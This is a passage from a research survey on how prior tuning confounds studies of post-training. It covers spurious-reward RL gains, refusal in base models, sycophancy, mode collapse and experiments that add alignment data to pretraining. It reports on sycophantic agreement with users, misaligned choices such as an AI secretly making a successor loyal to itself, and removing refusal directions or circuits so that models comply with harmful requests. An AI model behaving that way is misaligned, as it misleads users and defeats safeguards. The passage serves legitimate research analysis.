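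Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether midtraining has this effect. They took checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its development, trained each one with correct or random rewards, and tested it on newly generated arithmetic word problems:

| Checkpoint | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
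| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into midtraining | not given here | 26.8 points |

The last two checkpoints are 5 billion tokens apart, about 0.1% of the training up to that point, so the gain probably came from the change in data rather than the amount. Because the researchers generated the test problems themselves, memorised answers can't explain the gain.

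The effect was unstable. Four of eight runs at the last checkpoint reached between 59% and 77.5%, and these produced most of the average gain. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. This instability may be why Shao and colleagues saw little improvement in the finished OLMo 2. The experiment also can't show which part of the midtraining mix was responsible.

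Two further experiments narrow down the cause. In one, Mao and colleagues trained the checkpoints from just before and just after the start of midtraining on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When they came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many of the sampled answers are correct, so it can't explain why models trained on the same samples gained different amounts.

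In the other experiment, the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run ever scored above 23%. Since the model had no problems to solve or answers to recall, at least some of the gain must come from changing how it responds to a request for mathematics, which prior tuning also trains.

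### How the explanations fit together

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the dispute as open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. But the explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Wu and colleagues themselves use clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers. The model is already likely to produce memorised answers and to write code, so training that strengthens likely output would strengthen both.

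Memorisation probably explains much of Qwen2.5-Math's gain on MATH-500, since the gains largely vanish on AIME 2025. It can't explain OLMo 2's gains on newly generated problems. Clipping may help make a model's existing habits more frequent, but some models improve without it. The size of the effect depends on a model's training before reinforcement learning, which for Qwen2.5-Math probably included both leaked test questions and instruction or preference tuning. Researchers can't determine how much each contributes without Alibaba's training data.

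The starting score is uncertain too. Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. Part of the apparent gain from training may therefore only make up for an unsuitable prompt.

### Methods that need a random-reward baseline

Correct answers are expensive to collect, so researchers have proposed RLVR methods that need few or none. Some reward a model for agreeing with its own majority answer or for being confident, and others train on a single problem. Wu and colleagues describe several methods with large reported gains on Qwen2.5 that fail to transfer to Llama or OLMo.

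The usual evidence for such a method M is the gain Y(M,1) − Y(none,1) on an exposed base. A better measure of what its reward contributes is

Y(M,1) − Y(random,1),

where the second model trains in the same way but with random rewards. In Shao and colleagues' results, this cuts the gain from majority voting from 27.1 points to 5.7 and the gain from a single problem from 26.0 to 4.6. It also cuts the gain from correct rewards to 7.7, so the methods that use few or no labels still do nearly as well as full supervision. What changes is how much any of them seems to teach.

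One random run is not enough for a baseline. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, only half the runs from one checkpoint reached 59% or more, so a researcher with a single control run could have found either a very large effect or almost none. The control needs at least as many repeats as the method under test.

A random-reward baseline on Qwen also cannot show how a method would do on other models. On MATH-500, every reward in the table except the one for boxed answers brought the model's score to between 71% and 79%. If that is close to the highest score the model can reach, even a good method may show little advantage. Shao and colleagues also found that models that had already been through reinforcement learning gained little from nearly any reward.

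As with Akter and colleagues' models, matching the starting scores doesn't solve the problem. Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%.

A method needs to be tested on several model families and against a random baseline, as the lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends. Shao and colleagues did this for two published methods, using ten models. Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on its own majority answers to the test questions, and the other method trains it on a single problem. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others.

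Later studies have mostly extended the work on random and wrong rewards. In 2026, studies by Yan, Clay, Mao and their colleagues tested spurious rewards on models from the Llama, OLMo or SmolLM families, but none repeated the majority-vote or single-problem comparison. The evidence on those two methods in models other than Qwen still comes mainly from Shao and colleagues' June 2025 experiments.

### How far this applies to preference tuning

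None of these studies trained a model on judgements of which response is better, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference tuning. How far their results apply to it depends on the algorithm, the prompts and the behaviour.

RLHF is the closest case because GRPO took its clipping from PPO, which OpenAI used in RLHF for InstructGPT. Any bias from clipping could therefore occur in RLHF too. However, RLHF usually penalises drift from the starting model, which should limit how far random updates can take it, while Chen and colleagues set that penalty to zero.

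DPO has no clipping and does not sample new answers during training. For two responses a and b, let

z = β [ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ],

where π₀ is again the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. DPO minimises −log σ(z) if a is the preferred response and −log σ(−z) if b is, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If a coin toss decides which one counts as preferred, the average loss is

−½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z),

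which is smallest at z = 0, where training starts. On average, random labels therefore give DPO no reason to favour either response. In practice a model can still memorise the random labels in a fixed dataset, but the clipping mechanism has no counterpart here.

The choice of prompts matters as well. Clay and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Training on the mathematics problems improved its scores. Training on the conversations barely changed its score on MATH and lowered it on AMC, another competition test. The two sets differ in size as well as subject, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prompt variety. The conversations are the more relevant case because preference tuning normally uses varied prompts.

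They also gave random rewards to three versions of Olmo 3: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the model after DPO. The Olmo team had already reported that random rewards don't raise the base model's scores. When trained on 10,000 mixed prompts, all three eventually gave more random answers, but this happened later in models that had already been through more stages of tuning. The instruction-tuned model's scores in mathematics, knowledge and instruction following collapsed after about 400 steps. Training it on 100 mathematics problems instead lowered its GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%, but its instruction-following score only from about 79% to 77%.

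Random rewards did not improve instruction following in either case, so researchers shouldn't assume that these rewards will produce the same large false gains in alignment experiments as in mathematics. But the delay is a form of the same confound. Suppose a researcher uses a base model with a lot of prior tuning to test whether a preference method tolerates careless human raters. The earlier tuning may have made the model's good behaviour hard to disrupt, and the researcher could wrongly credit the method.

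## Refusal, sycophancy and other behaviours credited to safety training

Developers rely on post-training to make models refuse dangerous requests. But some base models already refuse them, and some already tend to agree with whatever opinion a prompt contains. Researchers need to know how much of the behaviour was present in the base model before they attribute refusal to safety training or sycophancy to preference tuning.

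### Base models that refuse harmful requests

Researchers used to assume that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. In 2024 a team tested this on three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. By subtraction, chat tuning accounts for 42 percentage points, less than half of the chat models' refusal rate.

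Later tests confirm that many base models refuse, but at very different rates. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, measured refusal rates of 48.0% for Llama 3 8B, 35.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and 15.6% for Mistral 7B. On another set of 200 requests, *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports 29.5% for a Ministral base model, 47.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 97.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that the base version of OLMo 2 1B rarely refused, while all its later checkpoints refused nearly every harmful request.

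Qwen3.5-9B already refuses 97.5% of the 200 requests, so a safety method can improve the response to only five of them, which is an extreme ceiling effect. In OLMo 2 1B, almost all the refusal appears in training after the base model, so the usual before-and-after comparison works well.

### Where the refusals come from

Base models could learn to refuse from chatbot text on the web, from instruction data, or from people who decline requests online. Filtering out examples of harmful compliance could also contribute.

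Chatbot text in the training data can't fully explain why base models refuse harmful requests, because two models that couldn't have been trained on ChatGPT transcripts also refused some in the 2024 test. LLaMA 1, whose web data stops in 2020, refused about half. Pythia 12B, an open model trained on a public corpus from the same year, refused 13%.

The wording of the refusals differed between models. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 often refused in the polished style of a chatbot. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and sometimes said that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. People write this online all the time, usually because they don't know the answer, so ordinary human text is a plausible source for LLaMA 1's refusals. The polished refusals are more likely to come from chatbot text or instruction data.

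This also shows a weakness in the scoring. A program that looks for "I cannot" counts a confession of ignorance as a refusal, even if the model has not reacted to the harm in the request at all. A better measure of learned caution is

refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests.

A model that refused half of the harmful requests and nearly half of the harmless ones would have learned very little about harm.

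The prompt affects refusal rates even more than the scoring does. Pythia refused 13% of requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though many of these refusals were again claims of inability. This 87-point increase is larger than the difference between the base and chat models in the 2024 test. A base model predicts what the character in the text would do, and may predict that an assistant would decline a request that a criminal's accomplice would accept. Researchers therefore can't use refusal rates from studies with different prompts to rank base models by their prior tuning.

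Filtering can increase the share of refusals in a corpus, even though it can't add new ones. Suppose a corpus contains 13 refusals for every 87 harmful answers. If a filter removes three-quarters of the harmful answers and none of the refusals, the share of refusals rises from 13% to 37%. Google has disclosed that it filtered Gemma 2's data, which could have had a similar effect.

Instruction data could have a larger effect, because it can contain refusals. Alibaba has disclosed using instruction data for Qwen2 and earlier models, but has not said whether it includes refusals. Other developers have openly added refusals. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for example, describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* suggests that filtering or safety examples may explain its results, but does not test either explanation.

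Human text is probably enough for a base model to refuse some of the time. It is harder to say how much the newer sources add. Meta's LLaMA 1, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 all refused about half of their requests, with no visible trend, although the requests and prompts differed. If chatbot text on the web were a strong cause, the later models should have refused more. Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5%, which is so far above the rest that deliberate safety data seems the most likely explanation, but only Alibaba can confirm it.

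### Whether post-training strengthens refusal or builds it

Researchers have also looked inside models to see whether post-training strengthens a mechanism that the base model already has. A common tool is the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests:

r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless),

where h is the list of numbers that represents the text at some layer of the model. Removing the part of h that lies along r makes many chat models stop refusing.

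In the 2024 experiments, this internal representation of refusal carried over between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, but less well in LLaMA 1. The team concluded that in the first two models, chat tuning mostly strengthens something pretraining has already built.

That conclusion is right about the declared tuning, but prior tuning would produce the same pattern. If a base model has learned from assistants' refusals, its refusal mechanism should resemble the chat version's, because both learned from similar text. LLaMA 1, which had the least opportunity to learn from such refusals, showed the poorest match between base and chat versions. However, three models are too few to establish the cause, and LLaMA 1 was also less capable than Gemma 2, which could explain the difference instead.

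Olmo 3 offers a better test because its data and checkpoints are public. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the refusal directions of the base and instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter models by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine was 0.155, while random directions with similar statistics stayed below 0.070 in 95% of cases, so the base model had a weak precursor of the instruction-tuned model's refusal mechanism.

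Fine-tuning changes many directions in a model, so a cosine of 1 is not a realistic benchmark. Reblitz-Richardson also tracked the model's representation of moral content, which had a cosine of 0.757 between its directions before and after supervised fine-tuning. The representation of refusal changed far more, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built most of Olmo 3's refusal mechanism.

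This is surprising, given that Olmo 3 Base had already trained on more than a million assistant conversations. Perhaps few of them contained refusals, or perhaps the model learned a different mechanism from them. Reblitz-Richardson followed the refusal direction through 13 checkpoints, and its cosine with the final one stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. These measurements can't show what midtraining contributed, because all 13 checkpoints came from the long-context stage, after the model had seen the conversations. The match may also be lower because the tuned model's refusal direction comes from a chat-template token, and the Olmo team had kept such tokens out of midtraining.

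Yu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for three other base models, which they call "pretrained-only". They searched each model for a refusal circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce refusals without the help of the other neurons in the same layers. They left the model's weights alone and trained an on-off switch for each neuron to minimise

α · (loss on refusals, circuit only) + β · (loss on harmful answers, circuit removed) + γ · (size of circuit),

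where α, β and γ set the weight of each goal. The resulting circuits contained under 1% of the neurons. With only the circuit switched on, every model refused all the harmful requests in a test set that the search had not used. With the circuit switched off, none refused any. On a second set of requests, HarmBench, switching off the circuit made harmful answers much more common:

| Base model | Refusals, first test set | Harmful answers on HarmBench, intact model | Harmful answers on HarmBench, circuit off |
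|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.0% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.2% | 32.7% | 88.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.6% | 42.1% | 88.1% |

The Mistral results suggest that the search did more than find an existing mechanism. Harmful answers rose by 46 points, although the model had refused only 15.6% of requests in the other test. Unless it refused far more often on HarmBench, much of the rise must come from requests it had answered badly or not at all. The search would cause this, because it chose the switches partly so that the model would give harmful answers using the remaining neurons.

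Choosing which neurons to keep is a form of training. Yu and colleagues compared their circuits with random sets of the same size, whose removal had much less effect, but they had not trained the random sets to produce compliance. Separate searches of the same checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average. The researchers take this to mean that the model implements refusal in several redundant ways, but the overlap would also be low if the search could assemble a refusing network from many different sets of neurons. The experiment shows that a little selection can bring out consistent refusal in these models. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration that pretraining built a refusal mechanism.

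### Agreeing with the user

Critics usually blame sycophancy on preference tuning. Raters may prefer answers that agree with them, and a model trained on their choices would learn to agree.

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic reported that RLHF was not the main cause of sycophancy. They gave models a short biography of a user, including the user's opinions, and then asked a question on which the user had a view. Large models agreed with the user most of the time, even before RLHF, and RLHF changed this very little. The researchers suggested that the base model had learned to do this from online discussions between people who share the same views.

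An independent test of OpenAI's models on some of the same questions found almost no sycophancy in base models. The questions had two answers, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree about half of the time:

| OpenAI model | Training | Average probability of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base (GPT-3) | 49% |
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised tuning | 60% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base (GPT-3.5) | 57% |
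| text-davinci-002 | Supervised tuning | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 93% |

Most of the proposed explanations for the disagreement failed. Counting how often the model preferred the agreeing answer, instead of averaging its probabilities, gave almost the same result. Adding a phrase from Anthropic's prompt changed davinci's result by only 3 points in a later run. Some people suspected that Anthropic's base model had first learned to imitate a polite assistant, which would have been a clear case of prior tuning, but one of the paper's authors said it had not.

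The remaining possible explanation is the pretraining data, which outsiders can't compare. OpenAI's documentation for *davinci-002*, a later base model, states that the company's base models "are not trained with instruction following" and that this model's data ends in September 2021. Anthropic has not released the models from its study. Since the two sets of base models gave such different answers, neither result supports a general claim about what pretraining does.

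OpenAI's results also show that the name of a training method explains little about its effect. The company described the training of text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 in the same way, but agreement rose 11 points over its own base model for the first and 38 points for the second. The base models differed, and the feedback data may have too, so neither result is well summarised as "supervised tuning causes sycophancy".

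*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examines the question in the internals of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used factual questions that the model answers correctly unless it first reads a wrong opinion. To find the attention heads responsible (the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another), they copied each head's output from a run without the opinion into a run with it. They then measured how far this restored the correct answer, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full recovery).

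Seven of the ten attention heads that carried the opinion most strongly in the instruction-tuned model were also among the top ten in the base model. Those ten heads had an average effect of 0.116 in the tuned model and 0.051 in the base model. Heads that retrieve the answer itself hardly changed, at 0.118 and 0.117. The researchers conclude from these figures that post-training amplifies the mechanism but does not create it.

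Choosing the heads that were strongest in the tuned model exaggerates the growth somewhat, because some of them will have scored highly by luck. Across all the early heads, a given effect in the base model corresponded to one about a third larger in the tuned model, compared with a doubling among the top ten. But selection can't explain all of the growth, since the answer-retrieving heads were selected the same way and showed none.

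If Llama 3.1's base version had prior tuning, assistant training may account for more of the effect than the comparison shows. Declared post-training added 0.065 of the final 0.116, or 56%. The other 44% could have come from human text, assistants' text in the pretraining data, or both. Training on assistant behaviour therefore accounts for between 56% and 100% of these heads' effect, unless prior tuning weakened the heads.

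The prompts also complicate the comparison. The base model has no chat template, and the researchers doubted that it would reliably understand "I" as the user, so they replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)" for both models in this comparison. A text-completer has good reason to repeat that answer, since documents are usually consistent. The shared heads may therefore carry any answer stated earlier in the text. A model could easily learn to do this from human writing without any assistant data, but it would then be a general reading skill that sycophancy relies on, not a tendency to please people.

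### A method wrongly credited

The best-known case of researchers crediting a behaviour to the wrong method involves text-davinci-002, the tuned model with the highest score in OpenAI's table. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described how the model put nearly all its probability on a few outputs when many would have been reasonable. For example, it strongly favoured particular numbers when asked for a random one. The article's original title wrongly described this behaviour as "due to RLHF".

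OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains why people thought it had. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described RLHF, and the company also called its public models InstructGPT, but a side note said that these used a "similar but slightly different" method. The writer had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had corrected the assumption.

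OpenAI later disclosed that the method, which it called FeedME, was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. An OpenAI researcher added that these outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with few if any from base models. OpenAI did not specify how it had trained those earlier models. If some had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their behaviour from these outputs, and the original title would have been partly right.

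Selecting top-rated outputs can also produce mode collapse without any reinforcement learning. Let w(x) be the chance that raters give output x the top mark. If each new model learns perfectly from the selected outputs of the one before, then after k rounds

pₖ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · w(x)ᵏ.

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and raters give one the top mark 60% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the model is repeatedly fine-tuned on only its top-marked answers, the favoured answer's share rises from 50% to 75% after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three. After k rounds, the distribution is the same as the ideal solution for RLHF with a penalty strength of 1/k and a reward of log w(x), where w(x) is the chance that answer x gets the top mark. The labels "supervised" and "RLHF" are therefore poor guides to how much preference a model has absorbed. A base model whose developer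 adds highly rated chatbot answers to its corpus gets one such round before its release.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* tested the original claim that RLHF causes mode collapse and found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF. In some cases, the RLHF models' outputs were more varied than those of base models. This is good evidence against RLHF as the special cause, although it doesn't show that RLHF never narrows a model's outputs.

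The early comparisons also used the wrong baseline. They compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the GPT-3 base model, but OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002. The two models therefore differed in their base as well as in tuning. Researchers could not have allowed for this, because OpenAI had not yet published which models were built on which.

### When the bias should work against the finding

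The finding in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* seems to hold even if the base models had hidden tuning. If that tuning had already made them behave like chatbots, comparing them with chatbots should understate the effect of post-training.

The study used transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* scores each model by its average loss on the participants' responses, so a lower loss means a better prediction of what people did. It reports the gap between a base model and its post-trained version as Cohen's d, the difference in average loss divided by the spread of the losses. Across generations of Qwen, the average gap for instruction-tuned models was:

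| Generation | Gap (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small by the usual standards of psychology, but the base model won almost every comparison in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

The researchers checked whether post-trained models predict people's choices worse than base models only because mode collapse makes them overconfident. Suppose people choose one of two options 70% of the time. A model that predicts 70% has an average loss of 0.61, and one that predicts 95% has a loss of 0.93, although both name the more popular option. If overconfidence were the only problem, post-trained models would still pick the most common response as often as base models do. They did so less often, so mode collapse can't be the whole explanation. The choice of prompt didn't create the gap either, since the main results used no chat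 template and adding one made the post-trained models worse.

Whether prior tuning biases the gap downwards is less certain than it seems. As in any before-and-after comparison, the true effect is larger than the measured one only if prior tuning raises the base model's loss by more than it raises the post-trained model's. But prior tuning can act in several ways:

| What prior tuning does | Base model's loss | Post-trained model's loss | Measured gap |
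|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the base model answer like a chatbot | Rises | Changes little | Shrinks |
| Helps the base model follow the experiment's instructions | Falls | Changes little | Grows |
| Makes later post-training change the model more | Changes little | Rises | Grows |

Instruction data could plausibly help the base model. Each transcript begins with the participants' instructions, such as which key to press for a real word and which for an invented one. A base model with practice at following instructions may predict valid responses better, whereas a post-trained model already has that practice. Newer Qwen base models did predict people better than older ones. Prior tuning could therefore have helped widen the gap between base and post-trained models, so the widening isn't good evidence against its influence. Better pretraining or published accounts of the experiments in the training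 data could also explain the improvement.

The study's measure of the gap, Cohen's d, adds another uncertainty. It divides the raw difference in losses by their spread, so if newer models' losses vary less, the same difference produces a larger d.

The main finding holds whichever direction the bias runs. Olmo 3 Base had documented instruction data in its training, and later post-training still made it less human-like, so declared post-training has this effect even on a base model already exposed to instruction data. The researchers' suggestion that newer post-training methods do more damage than older ones has weaker support because it rests on the Qwen models alone.

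## Experiments that add alignment data to pretraining on purpose

Researchers who study released base models usually have to infer how much prior tuning the models had. Researchers who train their own base models can set the amount themselves. If two models differ only in the alignment data added before post-training, the difference between their scores is the effect of that data. The Olmo 3 team used matched midtraining runs to measure this effect on knowledge, mathematics and code, and other experiments have measured it on toxicity, refusal and the choices a model makes when acting as an AI assistant.

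### Preference scores in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. Despite the title, the preference scores came from programs, such as a classifier that rates how toxic a sentence is.

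Conditional training performed best overall of the five methods. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, based on its score, and then trains on everything by next-token prediction. To get good text, the user prompts the model with the "good" marker. Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

Korbak and colleagues also trained models normally at first and added the scores only for the last half or last tenth of training. On personal information, where lower is better, the result was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with it for the last half and 0.0023 with it for the last tenth. The models that started earlier also saw more scored text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and quantity.

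Conditional training can also leave preference data in a base model with no outward sign of it. If the model learns perfectly and the user supplies no marker, its sentences follow

p(x) = p(good) · p(x | good) + p(bad) · p(x | bad),

which is the distribution of the original corpus. A researcher who didn't know about the markers would find an ordinary level of toxicity, although the model had already learned to tell good text from bad.

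### Training on stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models behave like the AI systems they read about. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text and midtrained them on another 50 billion. The four main versions were:

- Unfiltered, trained on the ordinary corpus.
- Filtered, without most text about AI. A blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the team filled the gap with more of the remaining text.
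- Misaligned, trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents in which an AI takes a harmful option, about 1% of all tokens.
- Aligned, the same but with documents in which the AI takes the acceptable option.

The synthetic documents include news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. Chat models wrote both sets, so the aligned and misaligned versions differ in what the AIs in the text do, but the assistant's writing style is roughly the same. The unfiltered version differs from each of them in both respects.

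To score the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from texts about AI safety. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned option, averaged over eight versions of the prompt, half with the options swapped. A model whose choices didn't depend on the content would score 50%. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

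| Base model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned | 9.2% | 5.9% |

The aligned documents had a large effect that extended to the questions without matching documents, although the same model wrote both sets of questions and both cover similar risks. The misaligned documents had a small effect that did not extend to those questions. The unfiltered model's 44.7% is close to 50%, so the model is better described as nearly indifferent than as inclined to misbehave.

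The 14-point drop from filtering may not be due specifically to removing stories about dangerous AI. The team designed the blocklist to miss as little as possible, so it also removed documents for containing terms such as "transformer" or "OpenAI".

Even the unfiltered model was not a clean base, because DCLM's quality filter favours pages that resemble GPT-4's answers and the midtraining mix included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. All four versions shared this exposure, so it can't account for the differences between them. However, the added documents might have had a different effect on a cleaner model.

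### What remains after identical post-training

Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then DPO on roughly 260,000 preference pairs. They also trained versions in which the synthetic documents were added only late in base training. Some of these were trained on about 500 million tokens of the documents during midtraining, the last 9% of base training. Others were trained on the same documents in an extra billion-token stage after midtraining. Tice and colleagues call this stage the final 1% of base training, but it is about 0.2% of the tokens.

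The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned option on the questions with matching documents:

| Synthetic documents | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, told it is an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 20.2% |
| Aligned, final stage only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% |
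| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned, final stage only | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% |

The model trained on aligned documents throughout led the unfiltered one by 35.5 points before post-training and by 21.7 afterwards, without a system prompt. Post-training made all three aligned models worse. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the post-training safety examples dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test is about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

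Training on misaligned documents late left the post-trained model about 10 points worse than the unfiltered one, but training on them throughout left it 8 points better. The team suggests that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that learns about it early. But the model trained on these documents throughout had already become less misaligned early in midtraining, while they were still being included at the same rate, and the team has no clear explanation for that.

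### Timing and quantity

In the base models, documents seen later in training had larger effects. After post-training, the model that saw aligned documents throughout did best, at 13.2%, against 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the final stage. That gap is too small to show that starting early is better. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the two models scored 9.3% and 9.4%. When the team repeated the experiment on the filtered corpus, the final-stage model did better without a system prompt, at 11.9% against 15.6%, but worse with the other prompts.

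The model given synthetic data throughout training also saw 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, eleven times as many as the others. Documents added late in training were therefore far more effective per token.

The two late models were trained on the same quantity of documents, and the final-stage model did better both before and after post-training. But the documents made up half of its final stage and only 1% of the other model's midtraining, so its advantage may come from their higher concentration rather than their later position in training.

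These results matter for anyone who uses a base model with an undocumented final stage. Suppose that a researcher has three of these base models, doesn't know about the synthetic documents, and wants to measure what post-training does. The prompts for the base models said that the model was an AI, so the fairest comparison is with the last column of the table:

| Documents in the final stage | Apparent effect of post-training on misaligned choices |
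|---|---|
| None | Falls by 3.7 points |
| Aligned | Rises by 13.5 points |
| Misaligned | Falls by 26.0 points |

The same post-training can seem to do very little, make the model worse, or work well, depending on the documents used in pretraining. The documents responsible for this 39.5-point range made up less than 0.1% of the training tokens, so a developer could add them and still truthfully describe the corpus as more than 99.9% ordinary text. General benchmarks might not reveal them either. After post-training, the final-stage misaligned model averaged 0.49 on seven tests of ability, the same as the unfiltered model.

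Scores before tuning were again a poor predictor of scores after it. The model trained on aligned documents only in midtraining started slightly ahead of the one trained on them throughout, but ended 11 points behind it.

Ordinary instruction data would probably have a smaller effect, because Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents about each test scenario. When they used 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include kindly AI characters, the improvement was much smaller. A critic of an early version guessed that much of the main effect came from the similarity between the documents and the questions. The team replied that the stories also had a lower density of direct description of how the AI should behave, perhaps a twentieth as much. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations by writing stories and articles about the same scenarios.

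### Refusals and the effect of further fine-tuning

*Safety Pretraining* reports a case in which prior tuning seemed to make no difference until the researchers trained the models further. The team built models of 1.7 billion parameters, some on ordinary web text and some on a corpus in which language models had rewritten harmful pages as careful explanations, refusals or moral lessons. As base models, the ordinary version complied with 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-trained version with 11%. After instruction tuning that included safety examples, both were near zero. The team then fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and the gap returned:

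| Pretraining data | Compliance after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Tagging harmful text during pretraining, and steering the model away from the tags when it generated answers, lowered the rate to about 8%. Researchers who stopped after safety tuning would have concluded that the two base models were equally good starting points, because neither had room to improve.

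Filtering out harmful text made compliance slightly more common. This counts against the idea that filtering alone explains why some released base models refuse, although the result comes from one small model after two rounds of fine-tuning.

Tice and colleagues got a different result from further fine-tuning. In an early version of their work, about 120 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning returned some models to the misalignment rates they had before post-training. In the revised version, with new models and 728 million tokens, the models stayed close to their post-trained rates. The tests also differ, since one measures compliance with harmful requests and the other choices between two options. Whether prior tuning resurfaces may therefore depend on the behaviour, and one experiment isn't enough to rule it out. Aligned documents also didn't protect against harmful fine-tuning. All of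 the team's models became broadly misaligned when trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of safety data and varied when they were introduced. The models trained on 600 billion tokens, with safety data added from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, they trained only on safe web text.

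With ordinary sampling, the base models that first saw the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, and the one that never saw it was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing the data at 20% worked best. But with a search method that avoids text the model associates with the harm tag, including the data from the start worked best. The same base models can therefore rank differently depending on how a researcher generates their answers.

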